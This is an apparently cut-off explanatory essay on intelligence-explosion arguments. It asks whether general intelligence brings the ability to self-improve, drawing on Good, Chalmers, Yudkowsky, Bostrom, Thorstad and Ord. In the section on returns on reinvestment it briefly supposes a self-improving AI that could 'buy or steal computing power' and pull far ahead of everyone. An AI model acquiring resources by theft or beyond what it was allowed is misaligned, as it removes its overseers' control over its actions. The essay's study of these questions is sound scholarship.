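# Whether Intelligence and the Ability to Self-Improve Can Come Apart, and How Surroundings Limit Recursive Self-Improvement

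## The intelligence-explosion argument and the two abilities it joins

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise of artificial intelligence (AI) far beyond human level, in which each generation of AI systems helps build a better one. The statistician Irving John Good introduced the idea in the 1960s, and it still underlies many arguments about how fast AI could advance and how much warning people would have. The argument joins two abilities. The ability to affect the world is how much a system can bring about outside AI research, for example in science, business, persuasion or conflict. The ability to improve AI is how much a system can improve itself or its successors. Good inferred the ability to improve AI from great general intellectual ability in a single sentence, which is the subject of much of the later dispute.

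### Good's argument step by step

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of these activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, so long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

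The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplied a step missing from Good's argument. Suppose people designed the first ultraintelligent machine. Because it is better than people at designing machines, it can design one better than any that people could design, and therefore one better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that Good left this repetition implicit, though the explosion depends on it.

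The step from "surpasses us in all intellectual activities" to "designs better machines" is valid, but only because of the word "all". A machine that outdid every scientist, general and novelist but could not improve a computer chip would not count as ultraintelligent. The definition therefore leaves open whether a real machine that surpasses people at most intellectual activities will also surpass them at designing machines. People usually fill this gap by assuming that intelligence is one property and that systems can be compared by how much of it they have. Chalmers states this assumption openly, concedes that someone might reject it, and adopts it as a simplification. If several distinct abilities matter, a machine may be good at one and bad at another.

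Good's earlier version of the argument required more than general intelligence. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had people first educate the machine and "teach it its own construction", then ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. In both papers, he also considered a machine that refuses to design its own replacement, and answered that it could still improve itself by becoming larger or acquiring new equipment. He did not pursue the fact that somebody has to supply that equipment.

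"Better" also doesn't specify the size of the gain. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale and its successors add 50, then 25, then 12.5, and so on. The machines keep improving forever, but none reaches 200. Ruling out such a series requires a further claim, such as the proportionality thesis, which holds that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Good also compared his machine with "any man", one person at a time, whereas today's AI comes from large companies. A machine could outdo each of their researchers individually and still achieve less than they do together.

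### One ability without the other

People often have one skill but lack a related one. A fine surgeon may be hopeless at training surgeons, and a coach who cannot play may produce champions. Similarly, one AI system might run a business or win an election campaign but contribute nothing to AI research, while another might halve the cost of training the next model but be of little use elsewhere. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of this split, in which narrow capability finds better algorithms and broad capability does the other work that matters. In the model, only narrow capability feeds back into AI progress.

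The comparison with a coach is imperfect because champions are not necessarily good coaches, so a coach's success may stop with the players. An intelligence explosion needs systems that are better than their makers at building further systems. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with making this the defining feature of recursive self-improvement, in which a system's capacity to improve must grow, not just its performance at tasks.

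### What AI can improve

Other writers use the term recursive self-improvement more loosely, for any process in which AI helps build better AI, which in turn helps build better AI, with or without human help. Ord applies it even where humans still do almost all the work, and where the gains soon taper off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the process need not involve one program rewriting itself. It can involve a whole research organisation of people, AI agents, automated tests and computers.

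Within such a process AI can work on several different things:

- A system can adjust its own weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training sets.
- It can rewrite the program around the model, often called the harness or scaffold: instructions, tools, memory and the code that decides when to stop.
- It can improve the training method, so that the next model costs less or can do more.
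- It can design a new successor outright, or better chips for that successor to run on.

Ways of improving AI differ greatly in speed and reach. Ord estimates that one round of improvement takes seconds for a better scaffold, months for a better method of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), and decades for a replacement for the light-based machines that print today's most advanced chips. The quick rounds change only a small part of what makes AI good at research. An agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold while the model inside stays the same will probably make some gains and then stall.

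*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on "self-improving" AI from 2024 to 2026 and found that nearly all concern bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside test. For example, a model may correct its own draft, but the gain disappears when the task ends, so it does not compound. In open-ended self-improvement, the system also changes the test or the process by which it improves.

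### Why a feedback loop or full automation is not enough

A feedback loop is a process whose output becomes an input to its next round. Cunningham and colleagues write that most technologies are arguably part of one, and that AI has been for a long time. Engineers use computers to design computers, for example. Being part of a loop doesn't determine how fast a technology improves, because each round can return a little less than the one before.

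Full automation of AI research, in which AI does all the work of finding and testing improvements, is a much stronger condition. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish it from automatability, the point at which AI can match human researchers on its own at equal cost, because a laboratory could reach that point and still keep its staff. They cite Good's sentence as an example of treating automation as sufficient for an explosion. They argue that it may not be sufficient, because ideas may become harder to find or another input, such as computing power or data, may run short. Automation might make research ten times faster overnight, after which the pace might hold steady or slow. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, therefore treat the initial speed-up and any later acceleration as separate questions.

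Self-sustaining acceleration is progress that keeps speeding up even when outside inputs such as staff and chips stay fixed. Whether a self-improvement loop reaches this point depends on how much each improvement helps produce the next.

### The growth condition

Economists measure such returns with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay the same. Doubling the input doubles the output if the elasticity is 1, quadruples it if the elasticity is 2, and raises it by about 41 per cent if the elasticity is 0.5.

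In AI research the input is effort and the output is better technology, which the laboratory can turn back into effort. If new algorithms halve the computing power that an AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Davidson and colleagues ask how many times the output doubles when the total effort so far doubles, and call the answer *r*. Their example starts with 200 units of input that yield 20 units of output. The system reinvests a tenth of the output, 2 units, so its inputs grow by 1 per cent. Once inputs have reached 400, growth depends on *r*:

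| *r* | Output from 400 units of input | Reinvested | Growth of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 28 | 2.8 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 40 | 4 | 1% |
| 2 | 80 | 8 | 2% |

Progress speeds up if doubling research effort more than doubles research capacity, and slows if it less than doubles it, although capacity keeps rising. Human population growth is a historical example of speeding up. According to Davidson and colleagues, the population took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million, but 40 years to grow from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion. More people grew more food, and they also found better ways to farm.

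In symbols, if *E* is the total effort so far, then

d*E*/d*t* = *kE*<sup>*r*</sup>,

where *k* is a constant. Each doubling of *E* takes 2<sup>1−*r*</sup> times as long as the one before. At *r* = 0.8 that is about 15 per cent longer, and at *r* = 1.2 about 13 per cent shorter. At *r* = 2 each doubling takes half as long as the last, so if the first takes twelve months, infinitely many fit into twenty-four.

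Cunningham and colleagues break the same condition into links. Better algorithms raise AI capability, and higher capability speeds the discovery of further algorithms. The strength of this path is the product of its two elasticities, so one weak link can hold back the whole path even if the other is strong. They then add the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, which reflects whether ideas are getting harder to find. Growth accelerates only if the sum exceeds 1. Suppose the direct effect is 0.4, the elasticity of capability to algorithms is 0.5, and the elasticity of discovery to capability is 0.8. The sum is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, and growth slows. If the elasticity of discovery to capability rises to 1.4, the sum is 1.1 and growth accelerates.

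In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate that AI was below the threshold for acceleration, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI models. Acceleration would require each extra point on the index to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent, and they estimated 9 per cent. Even that figure relies on a fourfold gain that engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported for themselves, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. They also think the return per point has been rising, so the estimate does not rule out acceleration soon.

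### Why acceleration may still fall short of an explosion

Passing the threshold does not guarantee staying above it. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs calculations on chips. If that code is already 50 per cent efficient, it can improve by at most a factor of two. AI that is good mainly at such problems would produce a burst of progress that then stalls. The acceleration might also be limited to narrow capabilities, with algorithms improving ever faster while AI's ability to affect the world barely grows. Davidson and colleagues expect any acceleration to end eventually, as returns fall near some physical limit. Whether it amounts to an explosion depends on how far AI has advanced by then.

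Cunningham and colleagues use a stricter definition still, reserving "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, as the equation above implies whenever *r* exceeds 1. By "explosive", Good meant only far faster than had ever occurred before in any science, and Chalmers doesn't require infinity either. Ord notes that improvement comes in rounds, and he calls the time each round takes the generation time. If that time never falls below some minimum, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite however large the gains become. Monthly growth of 10 per cent, then 20, then 30 would be a startling acceleration, but it wouldn't reach infinity in finite time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, and his result does little to rule out an explosion in Good's sense.

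### Limits and the three views

A limit on the loop is anything that reduces the gain from a round of improvement, makes the round longer, or caps the level the loop can reach. A shortage of chips for experiments might be such a limit. A limit on results is anything that reduces what a system of a given ability can achieve in the world without affecting how it improves. A law against machines prescribing medicines might do this.

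Writers disagree about whether the two abilities go together. Some think they do, because designing AI draws on the same general intelligence as other hard intellectual work. Good's argument needs something like this view unless the machine is defined as surpassing humans at all intellectual work, which includes designing machines. Others think a machine could be very capable in the world but mediocre at AI research, or the reverse.

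A third view holds that both abilities depend on surroundings, meaning tools, materials, data and earlier discoveries. Conscious Entities' *It's not Intelligence* (2016) gives the example of Hero of Alexandria, an ancient engineer who could design a steam engine but could not have developed it further without the metallurgy for strong boilers. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) argues similarly that if an AI system has to search for and pay for its hardware and data, further improvement should become harder as its intelligence grows, which would curtail an intelligence explosion.

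## The case that intelligence brings the ability to self-improve

The view closest to Good's is that building better AI takes no special talent beyond general intelligence. Yudkowsky defended it in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson and in a 2013 technical report. Chalmers and the philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to state what would have to be true for the improvement to continue.

### Intelligence turned on its own design

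Yudkowsky (2008), in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, imagines giving an AI system an ordinary programming task: write a better algorithm than X for storing and retrieving memories. The system uses its knowledge of programming, as it would to write a chess program. But it happens to store its own memories with X. If it finds a better algorithm, it can install that algorithm in itself and have a better memory for its next task, which may be another redesign.

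People cannot rewrite their own neural circuitry. Natural selection built the human brain, people used it to invent science, and engineers now use science to build bridges. Farming, science and professional specialisation all sped up human progress, but the underlying circuitry stayed much the same. An AI system could rewrite its equivalent of that circuitry. Yudkowsky therefore rejects the objection that humanity has been improving itself all along, and doesn't expect AI progress to follow past trends.

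Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", where optimization means steering the future towards preferred outcomes. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, could do this only in chess. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can study both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Yudkowsky's examples of what better thinking produces include a more persuasive argument and a faster chip. Under his definition, affecting the world through persuasion and improving AI through chip design are uses of the same ability.

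A definition can't guarantee that real machines will have both abilities. Yudkowsky accepts this, and offers the definition as part of his own theory.

### The argument from generality

A better reason to expect the two abilities together is that AI research takes general skills. Someone trying to improve a training method has to guess which of fifty ideas deserves scarce computing time, write the code, notice when a surprising result comes from a bug, and decide when to give up. Developing a drug or running a shipping company also takes planning, technical skill, experiment and judgement. A system with all of these skills should be good at much besides AI research.

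This inference runs from skill at AI research to skill in other fields. Good's argument depends on the reverse inference, which is a little weaker. A system that plans, programs and experiments well in other fields has most of the skills that AI research requires, but the ones it lacks may matter. For example, researchers may have to watch many training ideas fail before they can tell which will work. A generally intelligent system could probably learn this too, in which case the gap would delay self-improvement but not prevent it.

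Human test scores also support the view that intelligence brings the ability to self-improve. Yudkowsky notes that almost all measures of cognitive ability correlate strongly with one another. But all people have brains of roughly the same design, and Chalmers warns that correlations found among humans may not hold in artificial systems.

### Returns on reinvestment

A system that can redesign itself might still gain very little by doing so. Yudkowsky's central question is how much thinking ability a system gains when it puts its existing ability into developing better algorithms or acquiring more hardware, which he calls the returns on cognitive reinvestment.

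He compares this with a bond. Suppose a $100 bond pays $10 a year. After thirty years, an owner who spends the interest will have received $300, while one who reinvests it in bonds at the same rate will hold about $1,745. In symbols, reinvestment replaces *y* = *f*(*t*), where the amount depends only on time, with d*y*/d*t* = *f*(*y*), where the rate of growth depends on the amount already there. Yudkowsky uses this equation to explain why a trend from before the feedback loop may not continue once the loop begins. He doesn't think that solving such an equation would describe a real self-improving AI.

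Some systems that work on themselves gain almost nothing. In the discussion thread *sustained strong recursion*, Yudkowsky says that most AI systems will not take off, and mentions self-optimizing compilers. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a chip. When it compiles its own code, the new copy may run faster, but it produces the same translations as the old one, so compiling it again gains nothing. A reply points out that it is an open question which AI systems would do better.

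Yudkowsky describes the range of outcomes using a number from nuclear physics. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, reached a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. The growth was this slow only because some neutrons emerge late. If the neutrons that emerge at once had reached 1.0006 by themselves, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a feedback loop therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as how much it produces.

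With *k* below 1, AI research would stall. If performance rose only with the base-10 logarithm of the work, a million units of work would produce 6 units of performance, and adding those 6 units to the million would raise performance to just 6.000003. Millions of copies of a brilliant mathematician would then achieve little more than one copy would. With *k* slightly above 1, AI would gradually speed up the world economy, and no single system would matter much. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson. With *k* well above 1 and short delays, one system could rewrite its software, buy or steal computing power, and pull far ahead before anyone had to build a new chip factory.

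Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion, largely because of the evidence from human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. The human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet people can do far more than four times as much with it. He concludes that the returns to natural selection did not diminish steeply on the way to human intelligence. Hanson replied that a factor of four is far from enough to show this. Even if Yudkowsky is right about the past, the evidence stops at the human level, and an intelligence explosion would have to continue well beyond it.

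Hanson (2010), in *Is the City-ularity Near?*, also doubts that a single insight could make minds vastly better. He compares minds with cities, which work well when people get many details right, so nobody expects a deep theory of cities to suddenly produce a city worth far more than New York. If minds are similar, they will improve gradually. That would slow an intelligence explosion, but a more intelligent system might still be better at getting the details right.

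### Bostrom's rate of improvement

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) expresses the question of returns as a fraction. The reading guide *Superintelligence 6* gives the equation as

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, weighted by the quality of the work. Recalcitrance is the amount of this effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit.

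Suppose a system has an intelligence of 10 and does all the work of improving itself. It supplies 10 units of effort a year, and each further point of intelligence takes 10 units. It therefore gains one point in a year, or 10 per cent. By the time its intelligence has doubled to 20, it supplies 20 units of effort a year, and its growth depends on what has happened to recalcitrance:

| Recalcitrance at intelligence 20 | Points gained per year | Growth rate |
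|---|---|---|
| 20 (has doubled) | 1 | 5% |
| 10 (unchanged) | 2 | 10% |
| 5 (has halved) | 4 | 20% |

The example assumes that a system twice as intelligent supplies twice as much effort. Suppose instead that the system has become twice as good at law and medicine but no better at AI research. It would still supply 10 units of effort and, with recalcitrance unchanged, still gain one point a year. The equation describes this case too, so it gives no evidence that general intelligence brings skill at AI research.

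In Bostrom's model of an explosion, recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence, as in the last row of the table. People also contribute a fixed amount of effort, equal to the machine's at the start. Intelligence then grows at the rate d*I*/d*t* = *kI*(*I* + *c*), where *I* is the machine's intelligence, *c* is the human contribution and *k* is a constant. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2024), reports that intelligence in this model doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

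As evidence that recalcitrance falls, Bostrom cites Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Together with better software, he suggests, this doubled the capacity of AI systems every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant, because semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014 and the industry made up for it with far more labour and capital. Thorstad also argues that transistor counts do not measure intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent, so these figures imply that recalcitrance has been rising.

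Bostrom also suggests that one software insight might produce superintelligence, or that systems might improve rapidly once their general reasoning is good enough to apply to their own design. Thorstad answers that both are possible, but that there is no evidence that either is likely.

### Chalmers's induction and the proportionality thesis

Chalmers's version is a proof by induction, the method of showing that something holds for a first case and that each case leads to the next. Call the first AI system more intelligent than any human AI<sub>1</sub>, and its makers AI<sub>0</sub>. The argument has three steps:

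1. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, there is an AI<sub>1</sub>.
2. Each AI<sub>*n*</sub> will create an AI<sub>*n*+1</sub> significantly more intelligent than itself, unless a disaster, a lack of motivation or something similar prevents it.
3. A long enough series of such systems will include one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

The second step depends on the proportionality thesis. Suppose AI<sub>0</sub> has an intelligence of 100 and can build systems no higher than 110, the level of AI<sub>1</sub>. If design ability rises in proportion to intelligence, AI<sub>1</sub> can build a system of 121, which can build one of about 133. If design ability stays the same, AI<sub>1</sub> can build at best another system of 110, and the series stops.

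Chalmers describes several ways in which the thesis, or the series it supports, could fail:

- There may be an upper limit to intelligence, and people may already be near it.
- People may be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, even though such systems are possible.
- Returns may diminish. A 10 per cent gain in intelligence may lead to a gain of 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, so that the total levels off.
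- More intelligent systems may not be better designers.

Chalmers still finds the thesis plausible. He argues that human intelligence is probably nowhere near the physical limits, since it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached them. A 10 per cent gain in the relevant abilities might well lead to breakthroughs that make the next gain larger. He says the difference in design ability between Alan Turing, the computing pioneer, and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing helped to design the computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. Even if returns diminish, a modest rise in intelligence combined with a large rise in speed would have some of the effects of an explosion.

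Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for only one type of AI system, and only long enough for a hundredfold increase, which takes 49 generations at 10 per cent a generation.

Thorstad objects that Turing is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make, so the example can't show that returns stay high through dozens of later rounds. The example also depends on equating intelligence with design ability. Thorstad says many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems. Neither Thorstad nor Chalmers offers measurements for his comparison. Turing's machines could not design anything, so the example covers only one of the many steps the argument needs.

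### Thorstad's doubts about growth

Thorstad gives five general reasons for doubting that AI would keep improving at an accelerating rate. The first is that machines as far beyond people as people are beyond mice would be extraordinary, so anyone who predicts them should have unusually strong evidence.

His second reason is that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers find the easy ones first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Using AI researchers would not remove this difficulty, because it lies in the problem itself.

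The third is bottlenecks. If an algorithm spends a tenth of its time on steps that nobody can speed up, it will never run more than ten times as fast. The fourth is physical constraints. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, denser chips are harder to keep cool, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Fifth, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it.

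Progress can accelerate even as ideas become harder to find, because better AI also supplies more research effort. In the standard economic model that Ord sets out, progress speeds up if the extra AI researchers hasten discovery by more than the harder ideas slow it. Thorstad's examples suggest that ideas do become harder to find, but not that this slows discovery by more than the extra researchers would hasten it.

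All five reasons are about how fast AI would improve, not whether general intelligence brings skill at AI research. A machine could be the best in the world at AI research and everything else, and still improve slowly because the remaining problems were so hard.

### Does exponential computing power buy only linear gains?

Thorstad bases his fifth reason on a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, people used exponentially more computing power over time, but performance improved only linearly. If intelligence behaves the same way, computing power would have to grow faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially.

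The result for chess and Go depends on the scale. Those games use Elo ratings, and Ord points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure, playing strength. If one player has ten times the strength of another, the odds of winning are ten to one. On the usual chess scale, that is a lead of 400 points. Suppose, with invented figures, that every tenfold increase in computing power adds 200 points:

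| Computing power | Elo rating | Playing strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 2,200 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 2,400 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 2,600 | 32 |

The ratings rise linearly while strength grows exponentially, although both columns describe the same games. Thorstad asks his opponents to name a measure that shows exponential growth, and the odds of winning at chess are such a measure.

Strength in this table still grows more slowly than computing power, multiplying by 32 while computing power multiplies by 1,000. But if every tenfold increase in computing power had added 600 points, strength would have multiplied by about 32 each time, much faster than computing power, and the ratings would still have risen in a straight line. The straight line therefore doesn't show whether the returns are more or less than proportional. The other three fields don't use Elo ratings, so Ord's point doesn't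 rebut Thorstad's argument there, though we would also need to know what their units measure.

More computing power is also only one way to improve a chess program. Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue, which was rated around 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations a second, with the later program Deep Rybka 3, which reached 3,202 on 2.4 billion. If the ratings are comparable, better software made Rybka about an 18-to-1 favorite over Deep Blue with a fifth of the computing power. A self-improving AI would look for gains of this kind.

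The choice of scale also affects Chalmers's argument. He concedes that if it succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, so he restricts it to measures that match the intuitive idea of intelligence. Ord finds that some conclusions still hold after rescaling. If a quantity goes to infinity by a certain date, so does its logarithm. But whether growth is faster than exponential often depends on the measure. He also shows that we cannot tell from returns over a limited period whether an explosion will follow, since later returns may be higher or lower. This counts against both projecting the decline in research productivity that Thorstad describes indefinitely into the future and relying on Turing.

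Chess ratings do not measure how much a stronger system helps to build its successor, so the claim that intelligence brings the ability to self-improve still depends mainly on the skills that AI research shares with other difficult work. These shared skills are a good reason to expect that systems with more general intelligence will usually be better at improving AI, but they do not prove that this is true of every such system.

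## The case that the two abilities can come apart

Chalmers defends the argument for an intelligence explosion, but he also explains how the two abilities could diverge. In the section of *The Singularity* titled "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence", he drops the assumption that intelligence is one measurable property and replaces it with two capacities: one that compounds from generation to generation, and one that people care about, such as the ability to do science or win a war. An explosion in the compounding capacity matters to the rest of the world only if other capacities rise with it.

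### The capacity that compounds and the capacity that matters

Chalmers calls the compounding capacity *G* and gives programming ability as his example. People can probably build systems that program better than they do, and those systems may build even better programmers. He calls the capacity people care about *H*, which might be the ability to do philosophy, make weapons, take over the world, bring about peace or be happy. Many or most of these do not compound by themselves. For instance, a happy system is not obviously better at building happier ones. Such a capacity will explode only if it rises along with another that does compound.

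The argument rests on four definitions:

- *G*′ is the ability to create systems with *G*. If the best programmer that a system can build has a *G* of 110, the system's *G*′ is 110.
- *G* strictly tracks *H* if a system with more *G* always has at least proportionately more *H*. Twice the *G* means at least twice the *H*.
- *G* loosely tracks *H* if a high enough *G* guarantees any given level of *H*, however much *G* that takes.
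- *G* is self-amplifying if people can build systems with more *G* than they have themselves, and *G* strictly tracks *G*′ in those systems and their descendants.

Strict tracking means that if *G*(*a*) > *G*(*b*), then *H*(*a*)/*H*(*b*) ≥ *G*(*a*)/*G*(*b*). Loose tracking means that for every level *y* of *H*, there is a level *x* of *G* such that any system with *G* above *x* has *H* above *y*.

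*G*′ is one way to measure the ability to improve AI, while the ability to affect the world consists of many *H*s. According to the theorem, if *G* is self-amplifying and loosely correlated with *H*, both will rise far beyond human levels unless something stops the systems from building what they can build.

### The proof

The proof reuses Chalmers's induction. Suppose people can build a system with 1.1 times their own *G*. Because *G* strictly tracks *G*′, that system also has at least 1.1 times their *G*′, so it can build a successor at least 1.1 times as good as itself, and so on. After *n* generations, *G* is at least 1.1<sup>*n*</sup> times the human level, so it eventually passes any level. Because *G* loosely tracks *H*, so does *H*.

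The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected to the original argument on the grounds that a series of shrinking increases can approach a limit. In a 2012 reply to his critics, Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude such a series, because each system must exceed the last by at least a fixed amount. This answers the logical point but leaves open whether real systems will meet the definition. Self-amplification is the proportionality thesis applied to *G* instead of intelligence, so it still includes the growth assumptions that Thorstad considers undersupported.

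Chalmers also shows that *G* and *H* may compound together, with high values of both leading to significantly higher values of each. This would apply if AI research takes both programming skill and good judgement, and neither helps much without the other.

### How far *H* follows

Loose tracking is a weak condition. The table shows two ways *H* might depend on *G* when *G* rises by 10 per cent a generation. All the quantities start at 1. In the last column, *H* = 5*G*/(*G* + 4), which rises with *G* but never reaches 5.

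| Generations needed | *G* | *H* as the fourth root of *G* | *H* with a ceiling of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 10 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 49 | 100 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 194 | 100,000,000 | 100 | just under 5 |

When *G* has risen a hundredfold, its fourth root has risen only about threefold. The fourth root still satisfies loose tracking because it eventually reaches 100, but it takes 194 generations instead of 49. If each generation lasted three months, programming ability would rise a hundredfold in about 12 years, and the ability people cared about would take about 48 years. The theorem holds for both, but someone deciding what to prepare for would treat them very differently.

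The capped ability never explodes, even though every rise in *G* brings some rise in *H*, so that ranking the systems by either one gives the same order. A perfect rank correlation is therefore not enough for the theorem. Early measurements would also be misleading, because over the first 25 generations the capped ability rises faster than the one that eventually reaches 100.

Some real abilities probably have ceilings. Ord notes that even an optimal reasoner could lose an unbalanced game, and might be unable to predict a chaotic system. A world-class chess program loses to a competent player if it starts without its queen and both rooks.

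### Capable systems that design poorly

Conversely, a system can do well in the world but be unable to build anything better than itself. In Chalmers's terms, it has plenty of *H* but too little *G*′.

One of his examples is a brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. An emulated lawyer could do whatever the original lawyer did at a desk. But beyond a certain point, emulating the brain more accurately would not make it more intelligent, so the method that produced the lawyer would not lead to a better one. Human reproduction has the same drawback, since it creates systems of human-level intelligence but nobody knows how to improve it to produce geniuses.

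Chalmers expects emulations to help find a method that can be extended, because large groups of them on fast hardware could do research much faster than people. The separation between intelligence and the ability to self-improve might then be temporary, but it would end because the emulations were good researchers. It might last much longer if someone emulated only people from other fields, such as lawyers.

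Chalmers reports another example, a parody of Good's argument by a teacher in the audience at a discussion in Berkeley. In the parody, a superteacher is someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Few people expect one. Chalmers suggests that this is because it is far from clear that we can train a superteacher, and because a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching. The limits of the human brain might make the gains shrink with each generation.

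A defender of Good can reply that designing AI differs from teaching because a teacher has to work with the brain the pupil already has, whereas an AI designer can change the brain as well as the lessons. This difference removes one cause of shrinking gains, but it does not show that better designers produce proportionately better designers. The parody has the same logic as Good's argument, so whatever makes an intelligence explosion more plausible than a teaching explosion has to come from facts about AI.

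### Improvers that start out below human level

A self-improving system does not need much general ability to start with. Chalmers points out that if a system far below human level could build a more intelligent one, and the new system could do the same, the series could pass through human level. His theoretical example is the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber designed to rewrite its own program whenever it can prove that the change is worthwhile (*Gödel Machines*, 2003).

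The machine starts with two routines. One deals with the outside world and may be quite poor at it. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, which learns from rewards by trial and error, would do. The other searches for proofs. It works from axioms, statements that the machine takes as given, which describe the hardware, the machine's own starting program, what its makers know about the environment, and the rewards it is supposed to maximise. The machine then improves itself as follows:

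1. The proof searcher generates a candidate program for rewriting the machine's code.
2. It looks for a proof that running this program now would yield more expected reward than leaving the code alone.
3. If it finds one, the machine runs the program, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

Leaving the code alone has value because the searcher might find a better rewrite later. The proof has to account for this, so the machine won't accept a small gain if doing so would make it miss a larger one. Schmidhuber proves that each rewrite is therefore the best available, given the axioms, the machine's resources and its initial way of searching.

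A Gödel machine's ability to improve itself comes from its proof searcher, and the machine may have that ability while still being bad at everything else. But if the method worked, its general ability would rise, because the rewrites improve the routine that deals with the world. The Gödel machine thus shows that the ability to self-improve could come before general competence, but not that it could grow without limit while general competence stayed the same.

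The design also has a serious weakness. The logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, so a Gödel machine must ignore some improvements that would work. A real one, with limited time and memory, must also ignore those whose proofs are too long to find. Schmidhuber argues that if there is no proof that a change is useful, humans cannot do much either. That seems too strong, since AI researchers rarely prove that a new training method will help. They test it and keep it if the results improve. Chalmers wrote in 2012 that the gap between the theory and its implementation gave him pause.

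Evolution has led from unintelligent things to intelligent ones, but only indirectly. Humans arose through reproduction, variation and natural selection over many generations, without any ancestral ape designing them. Chalmers has a more direct kind of creation in mind. He regards people as the clearest case of a system that can amplify intelligence, and says it is not obvious that any less intelligent system can.

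The evolutionary discovery systems described by Chen and colleagues are a more modest, present-day example. They generate many variants of a program, test them and build on the best. They have produced algorithms and low-level chip code that are used in AI development. Such a system can make AI cheaper without being able to write a contract or plan a journey. But Chen and colleagues conclude that self-improvement is "only as real as its verification", and so far people supply the test and choose what the system works on.

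### Building the missing ability into another system

A brilliant AI designer that is hopeless at diplomacy might still be able to build a good diplomat. Chalmers uses this possibility to answer the worry that *G* and *H* may be poorly correlated. *G* only needs to correlate with *H*′, the ability to create systems with *H*. For example, better designers may be better at creating happy systems even though they are probably no happier themselves. *H* could then explode, either in the main line of designers or in offshoots from it, if the designers choose to build such systems.

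Human engineers already build machines that outperform them at particular tasks. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, though none of the people who built it could have. If design ability carries over in this way, the fourth root in the table matters much less. The designer's own skill at diplomacy might rise only threefold while the diplomats it builds improve a hundredfold.

Chess is a favourable case, however, because the makers of a chess program can play thousands of games and count the wins. Nobody can run a thousand peace negotiations to see which version of a diplomat does best. The reply is therefore strongest for abilities that a designer can easily test, and weakest for those that depend on rare events, slow results or knowledge that no one has written down. A designer with a very high *G* might learn to work from fewer examples, but it is a further assumption that it could do so for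 every ability that matters.

Chalmers also replies that the correlations need to hold only for some type of system that people can build. So a critic cannot refute the argument by pointing to one AI that programs superbly and does nothing else well. But each system must be able to build a more capable successor of the same type, and choose to do so. If developers select every generation for programming alone, they may move away from the designs in which other abilities improve too.

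### Where the argument can fail

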